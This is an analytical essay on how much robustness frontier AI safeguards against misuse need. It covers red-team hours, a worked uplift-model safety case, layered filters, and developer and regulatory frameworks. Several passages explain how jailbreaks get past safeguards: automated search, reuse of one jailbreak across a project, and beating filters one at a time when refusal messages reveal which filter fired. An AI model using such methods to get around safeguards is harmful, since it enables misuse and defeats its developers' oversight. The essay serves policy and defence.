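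Counting expert hours leaves out work done by machines. The Star describes a test in which the team's algorithm sent thousands of automated prompts before it got past an unnamed system's safeguards. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone has built such a tool, the next jailbreak may take little expert time. Developers also use automation. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 reports more than 700,000 hours of chip time spent searching for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI calls the later GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the comparison does not include a number of hours to add to the series.

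### A safety case, claim by claim

Whether seven hours is a serious obstacle depends on who is attacking and what they gain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could work this out. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk in a stated setting is acceptably low. The paper's example concerns an imaginary developer whose model could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. Its top-level claim is that, with safeguards, the expected harm the model adds is at or below a threshold T, measured for example in deaths or financial damage per year.

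The next claim is that the only dangerous pathway is novices using the model's help to attempt one kind of attack. Here, a novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt is more than two weeks of work. The developer relies on capability tests and expert judgment to rule out other pathways. The calculation therefore excludes skilled groups, unless the developer writes a separate argument for them.

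The developer then has to show that the red-team test is a conservative proxy for real misuse, meaning that any errors make the safeguards look weaker than they are. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the pathway. Red-teamers try to get useful answers, and the developer records how many requests each person has fulfilled after each hour. Several rules favour the attacker:

- Red-teamers are more skilled than novices on average, and earn bonuses for getting through.
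- They may tackle the easiest requests first, split them up, use other AI models and buy jailbreaks.
- They own no shares in the company, so they don't gain from a release.
- The developer doesn't train the safeguards on their attacks, except through the same routine patching that real users would face.

The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would stop the red team from working. In the main test, red-teamers learn when the system would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to replace a banned account, and the developer adds that time to the red-teamer's total for each ban. If a red-teamer would have lost four accounts and replacing one takes three days, the developer adds 12 days. This would overestimate the delay for an attacker who can buy accounts in bulk.

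A model of added risk, which Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, converts these hours into harm. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the average damage from a success, f(t) the distribution of the time people invest before they stop, and p(t) the chance of success for someone who invests time t. The expected harm per year is

$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

The developer calculates R without the model and again with the protected model, and the difference is the added risk. Safeguards enter only through time. If a novice would make Q requests a week without safeguards, and evading safeguards for r requests takes time E(r), then

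$$p_{\text{protected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unprotected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

A person who spends 10 weeks on useful work and 20 weeks on evading defences has the same chance of success as someone who spends 10 weeks with an unprotected model.

The remaining claims concern the period after release. The developer keeps the safeguards in place, continues the red-team test and corrects any dangerous weakness within a month, by restricting access if nothing else works. The estimate must also stay below the threshold during the month a correction might take. Clymer and colleagues chose a month as an arbitrary placeholder for whatever delay a developer can defend.

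### The calculation with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 novices a year begin an attempt. The project takes 50 weeks without the model and 10 weeks with an unprotected version. The red-team test suggests that evading the safeguards would add 20 weeks to the 10, for a total of 30. Anyone who gives up early fails, and anyone who finishes has a 5% chance of success. Each success causes $100 million of damage.

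| Situation | Weeks needed | People who last that long | Expected successes per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 50 | 2 | 0.1 | $10 million |
| Unprotected model | 10 | 40 | 2 | $200 million |
| Protected model | 30 | 10 | 0.5 | $50 million |

The protected model adds $40 million of expected harm per year, compared with $190 million for the unprotected one, so the developer can release the protected model if the threshold is $60 million. The safeguards still let through every novice who is willing to work for 30 weeks. They reduce the risk because three-quarters of the novices who would have finished in ten weeks without them give up before reaching 30.

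The added risk is higher if a jailbreak can be reused. If a novice can find one in two weeks and use it for the whole project, the total time falls from 30 weeks to 12. Thirty-five people would persist that long, so the expected harm is $175 million and the added risk is $165 million, almost as much as with no safeguards. Developers therefore have good reason to detect and patch jailbreaks quickly, even if they can't prevent people from finding them.

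The same numbers allow a rough check of the one-month rule. Suppose a public jailbreak immediately raises harm to the unprotected rate of $200 million a year, and the developer fixes it after exactly a month. The total harm for the year is then $62.5 million, and the added risk is $52.5 million, which is under the threshold. Two such months would raise the added risk to $65 million, which is over the threshold.

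This check is pessimistic in one respect, because harm would not rise at once. Novices would still need weeks to finish their projects. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, using example values they chose, risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so responding within a month was soon enough. If a harm takes only a few days or a few requests, this delay would give no protection. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases open.

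### When the month begins

The month starts when the developer identifies the weakness, so it may never start for a jailbreak that people use privately. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Verifying the fix takes time too. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the UK institute broke them, and The Decoder reports that the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

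A developer can withdraw a model within a month. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by removing access for everyone. Anthropic said the government had given only verbal evidence of a possible narrow, non-universal jailbreak. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes officials as improvising. In the safety case's terms, the two sides had no agreed estimate of how much risk a narrow jailbreak adds.

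SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic also said a wider review of recent usage had found no evidence of anyone getting past its safeguards to produce dangerous content. This is useful evidence if the review could detect attacks that the filters missed, but any attack missed by both would not appear in its findings.

### Two layers that each miss 10%

Most leading developers now combine several safeguards. Bengio and colleagues compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice does no harm if the next slice covers it. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get through both. In general, the share is

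$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{first misses})\times P(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first misses}).$$

If the second filter misses half of the attacks that got past the first, the combined rate is 5%. If both filters miss exactly the same attacks, it is 10%, and the second filter adds nothing. The two separate rates aren't enough to tell these cases apart, so the developer has to run both filters on the same attacks and count how many get through both.

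Filters often miss the same attacks. They may have been trained on the same examples, or neither may work well in an unusual language. Language-model judges tend to make the same mistakes, and attacks on one image purifier often work against others. Even a good measurement of overlap describes only the attacks in the sample. An attacker who adapts will look for inputs that both filters miss and can submit those every time.

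A system can weaken its layers further by revealing which filter blocked an attempt. Suppose two filters each independently let through one random attempt in 1,000. An attacker who must beat both at once needs a million attempts on average. If the attacker knows which filter blocked each attempt, and can beat each filter separately and then combine the solutions, the average falls to about 2,000. Real filters don't separate so neatly, but the example shows why a developer should give every blocked user the same uninformative message. *STACK*, by McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, calls the security of such combinations unclear and notes that few researchers had evaluated or attacked them.

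Layered defences have nevertheless helped. The UK institute links the rise from ten minutes to seven hours to new layers of monitoring, better safety training and faster fixes. The two models that withstood the leaderboard's tests also came from companies that had spent more than a year improving layered defences. Timm and colleagues recommend using different safeguards to check the user's messages, the model's reasoning, its internal activations and its answers. Identity checks and account bans may be even more independent, because clever wording doesn't give a user a new identity. Yet GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that current evaluations focus mainly on safeguards around the model and don't cover access controls or monitoring after release.

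### How much the estimate can bear

Some of the most important inputs to the safety case come from expert judgment rather than tests: the number of attempts, how long people keep trying, and the damage a successful attempt would cause. In the invented example, assuming 200 novices a year instead of 100 would double the added risk to $80 million and reverse the decision to release, even with the same safeguards and red-team result.

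Developers can correct such errors only slowly from experience after release. In the example, the protected model leads to an average of half a success per year, so the probability of a year without one is 61%. With the unprotected model, that probability is still 14%. If only ten novices try each year, the probabilities rise to 95% with the protected model and 82% with the unprotected one, so a year without a success is almost no evidence of whether the safeguards work.

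Rare catastrophes make the average damage just as uncertain. An average of $100 million could mean that 999 in 1,000 successful attacks cause $10 million of damage each and the other causes $90 billion. If the worst case happens once in 200 successful attacks instead, the average rises to about $460 million, and the protected model's added risk rises to $184 million. No attack test can show which of these two rates is right. Expected harm also treats a small chance of disaster as equal to a steady series of small losses with the same average, which many people would not accept.

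The uplift model assumes that attempts are independent, but one published jailbreak can help everyone at once. If 10,000 hobbyists each have a 0.1% chance per month of finding and posting one, somebody almost certainly will. A red team that is better than the average novice is then a poor proxy, because novices can copy the best posted attack. Clymer and colleagues reduce this problem by having the red team search the internet and black markets throughout the release. However, their simulation assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't increase the number of attempts, although publicity could well attract more people.

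An attacker stopped by one company's safeguards could also look for a less protected model, Timm and colleagues warn. The safety case compares risk against a world without this particular model. If a rival's poorly protected model already offers the same help, each company can therefore argue that its own release adds little risk, even if the two together have added a great deal.

The developer can allow for uncertainty by using cautious estimates, but the caution compounds. If five inputs that are multiplied together are each set at twice their likely value, the result is 32 times too high. Clymer and colleagues worry that such estimates would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. They call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is still generally more useful than no model. That seems right for comparing options, such as whether faster patching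 would reduce risk more than another filter, because many of the uncertain inputs affect both options equally. The argument is weaker when the answer depends on whether the total is just above or just below T.

Finally, the estimate can go out of date even if the safeguards don't change. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a hardened company network. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while both newer models succeeded in every completed run, without human help. The result shows that a jailbreak of the newer models would be worth far more to an attacker, but it doesn't show what ordinary users can do, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. In the invented example, a more capable model might cut the useful work from ten weeks to four. Evasion would still take 20 weeks, so the total would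 fall from 30 weeks to 24. If 15 people kept going for 24 weeks, compared with the ten who would keep going for 30, the added risk would rise from $40 million to $65 million, which is above the threshold, even though the red-team result would be the same.

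## What developers and regulators accept as adequate

In the invented safety case, the developer could release the protected model because its added risk of $40 million a year was below the $60 million threshold. Company policies and laws rarely set a threshold in dollars, but readers can still compare them by asking what attacks a safeguard must withstand, who checks that it does, what evidence counts, and whether the decision depends on any number.

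### OpenAI's robustness clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises not to release a model at either level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

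Robustness is only one way to meet that requirement. For each plausible known route to severe harm, the company must show at least one of three things: that users can't get dangerous help, that monitoring will stop them before the harm becomes unacceptable, or that the people with access won't misuse the model. A model that people can jailbreak may therefore still qualify if monitoring is good enough. This is reasonable because the aim is to prevent harm, but it means the framework sets no minimum level of robustness.

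The framework suggests better evidence than an attack success rate alone. For robustness, this includes attack tests that record success for a given amount of resources, jailbreaks found in earlier releases, and public bounties. For monitoring, it includes the time taken to patch a newly discovered jailbreak and the number of accounts that testers can open undetected. The company must also choose an "efficacy threshold" for every safeguard, but the framework doesn't give any, so an outsider who sees a test result can't tell whether the safeguard passed.

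OpenAI does most of the checking itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and may decide without the group. The board can reverse leadership's decisions. Outside experts test the safeguards if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

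### The release of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws. OpenAI's 2025 framework had said that development of such a model should halt until the company had specified which safeguards would be adequate. It also said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Two weeks before the rating, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as future work.

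OpenAI instead published the standard in *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the rating. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems or carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

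The announcement's only figure for robustness to misuse comes from OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got past the model's refusals fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. The 8.5% doesn't measure how often a persistent user would succeed, and it leaves out the classifiers and account monitoring that back up the refusals. Without a required refusal rate, nobody outside the company can say whether 91.5% is adequate.

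OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, also relies on comparisons with Sol. It cites offline tests, internal and external jailbreak testing, retests of old jailbreaks and a new round of automated attacks. But Sol was never rated Critical, so being harder to jailbreak than Sol doesn't show that Astra poses less risk.

### Towards safety cases

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This would reverse the burden of proof, because training would stop unless someone had made the case for continuing. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.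 The proposal concerns training, when the main danger is what the model does by itself, so it doesn't settle how well a released model must resist its users.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, extends staged review to release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to the public. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, and weak evidence can stop training or delay a release. Before release, OpenAI rechecks the robustness of its most advanced models with an automated attacker, and outsiders test the most capable ones. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI must now present evidence at more points, but it still judges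 most of that evidence itself.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) requires a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level. An internal governance body decides whether the case is adequate. The framework calls for an assessment of how robust the company's safeguards are, but it doesn't set a threshold for attack success rate or expert hours.

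### Anthropic's retreat from a fixed promise

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was the closest of the three to a fixed rule. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it as defining capability levels and the protections each would require, and as committing the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place. The test in later versions was whether safeguards were robust to persistent attempts at misuse, again with no numerical threshold.

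Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it explained that it probably could not, or could only with difficulty, achieve high robustness against misuse by states on its own. It had hoped that governments would be coordinating on such safeguards by the time models became capable enough to need them. The April version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

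The new policy depends more on reporting. Anthropic (2026) says in its log of changes that it will publish risk reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can now request an outside review of those reports and approve the reviewers. The April version also makes clear that Anthropic remains free to pause when the policy doesn't require it, but leaving that choice to the company is a weaker promise than requiring a pause.

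### Twelve frameworks compared

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition.

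The scores measure written commitments rather than conduct, and the researchers acknowledge that scoring involved judgment. The criteria follow a proposal led by one of the researchers, so a company with a different view of good risk management would score badly. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The comparison between topics is more informative than the ranking. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every point would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. Companies could improve their governance by copying each other, but they have far fewer good commitments to copy on measuring risk.

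Stelling and colleagues suggest pairing each threshold for a model's measured danger with a threshold for its measured safeguards. If a model reaches the first, its safeguards must meet the second, and the company must explain why meeting it keeps the remaining risk tolerable. For example, if a model can guide a novice through most of a dangerous procedure, its safeguards might have to keep a skilled red team from finding a universal jailbreak for a stated number of hours. OpenAI has published danger thresholds in its framework, called High and Critical, but not the matching safeguard thresholds.

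### What laws and official guidance require

Four official documents deal directly with attacks on AI systems. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, from July 2025, covers the most capable general-purpose models. The NIST taxonomy of attacks is a voluntary reference work. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* in December 2025 as advice for people who build systems on language models.

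| Document | What a system must withstand | Who checks | Required number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Outsiders' attempts to alter its behaviour, including adversarial inputs and poisoned data | Usually the provider; an outside body for some products | None: robustness must be "appropriate" |
| EU code of practice | Pressure on safeguards, such as jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning | The provider and, with exceptions, outside evaluators; the EU's AI Office supervises | None: providers define their own acceptance criteria |
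| NIST taxonomy | Nothing prescribed | Nobody | None |
| UK guidance | Prompt injection, assuming that some attacks succeed | Whoever builds the system | None |

The AI Act requires providers to tell their customers what level of robustness they tested for and what level to expect, but it doesn't require them to reach a particular level. Technical standards are supposed to fill that gap, and a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement it covers. The European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline. The Act as passed would have applied its robustness requirements, in Article 15, from 2 August 2026. The lack of standards was a main reason the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, to December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

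For general-purpose models, EU and Californian rules rely on the companies' own frameworks. Providers can show that they comply with the EU rules by following the code, which requires such a framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise of a specific level of robustness than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, so the fines may discourage the precise commitments that would make the law useful. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company's practice meets both sets of rules.

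Of the four documents, only the UK guidance tells builders what to do when robustness is not achievable. It contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can largely prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model reads everything as text and has no such boundary, so the guidance warns that prompt injection may never be fully prevented. It advises builders to limit what a model can do after a successful injection, and says a language model may be unsuitable if the remaining risk is too high.

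American commitments are newer. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Neither commitment sets a level of robustness, although the January standards could. Even if they don't, an auditor could compare a company's test results with its private thresholds, such as those in OpenAI's framework.

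### How aviation gets from harm to a number

Aircraft designers do have numbers to meet. European and American guidance for large aircraft ties the permitted probability of a failure to the damage it would do:

| Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
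| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure comes from accident records. When regulators worked it out, there had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. That gave a tolerable rate for all system failures of 1 in 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that would be catastrophic, and divided the total equally:

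$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 0.1}{100}=10^{-9}.$$

No manufacturer can test for this failure rate directly, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead calculate it from the measured failure rates of parts. If two parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail in the same hour, the probability of losing it is 1 in 10 billion per hour, provided the failures are independent. Designers therefore also look for common causes, such as a fire that could destroy both parts.

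A similar calculation is easy to do for a chatbot. If society would tolerate one catastrophic misuse in 1,000 years, and people make 10,000 serious attempts a year, each attempt can have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of success. Testers would need about 30 million independent failed attempts to show that. But a published jailbreak could raise both the number of attempts and their success rate. Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards also doesn't give their combined failure rate when attackers look for inputs that defeat both.

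Aviation has no solution to this that AI developers could copy. The guidance requires more rigorous development and checking of software where an error would do more harm, but doesn't assign failure rates to software errors. European rules cover deliberate electronic attacks in a separate security assessment. Under the aviation standard, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. This rule carries over to AI better than the standard's probabilities because it doesn't depend on them. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a design in which one deceived model can't complete a disastrous action, which is the aim of CaMeL and restricted permissions.

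### Ways to decide how much is enough

Supporters of fixed thresholds want limits that outsiders can check. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit risk tolerance makes any later weakening of it visible, and that without one a company defines acceptable risk implicitly through the safeguards it chooses. Casper and Mindermann list practical thresholds for unacceptable biological and chemical risk as a research priority. However, a threshold needs a test, and developers will build safeguards to pass it, while attackers can use methods the test leaves out. A regulator could reduce this problem by specifying the attacker's budget instead of the attacks, and letting testers use the newest tools. Even then, a pass would mean only that these testers failed to break the safeguards, so thresholds are better suited to blocking a release than to justifying one.

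A safety case can take account of how a particular model will be used, who might attack it and which other safeguards surround it, while a single pass mark cannot. However, the company that writes the case also wants to release the model, and it chooses which threats to discuss. A reviewer can check every step of the argument and still miss an attack that nobody mentioned. Independent reviewers with time to run their own attacks would help more than a longer document. Someone also still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because a safety case only argues that the risk is below a chosen level.

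Developers and regulators can avoid the choice by judging a release by how much it adds to the dangers people already face. If a freely available model gives the same help, strict safeguards on another model may do little but inconvenience its users. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

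These conditions prevent a company from lowering its safeguards all the way to a rival's level, but standards could still fall in steps. Suppose a company's safeguards take an expert 20 hours to break and a rival's take one. The company could weaken its own until they take two hours and still be more protective than the rival. A third developer could then cite both companies to justify weakening its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn of this collective weakening and found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors. Only the condition about overall risk might stop this, and the company itself judges whether that condition is met.

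A developer can withhold a dangerous capability when a single failure would be catastrophic and nobody can show that safeguards will hold. OpenAI did this in part with Astra, releasing its advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the limits would also keep agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix vulnerabilities. Restricted access also depends on choosing the right people and keeping their accounts from being stolen.

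The benefit of withholding a model may not last long either. Casper and Mindermann put models with downloadable weights 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, depending on the capability. If that gap persists, holding back a closed model mainly gives defenders some months to repair their systems, which helps only if they can use the time and have access to the tools. The argument for withholding weights is stronger. A company that finds its online model too easy to jailbreak can add a filter, ban accounts or switch the model off, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.
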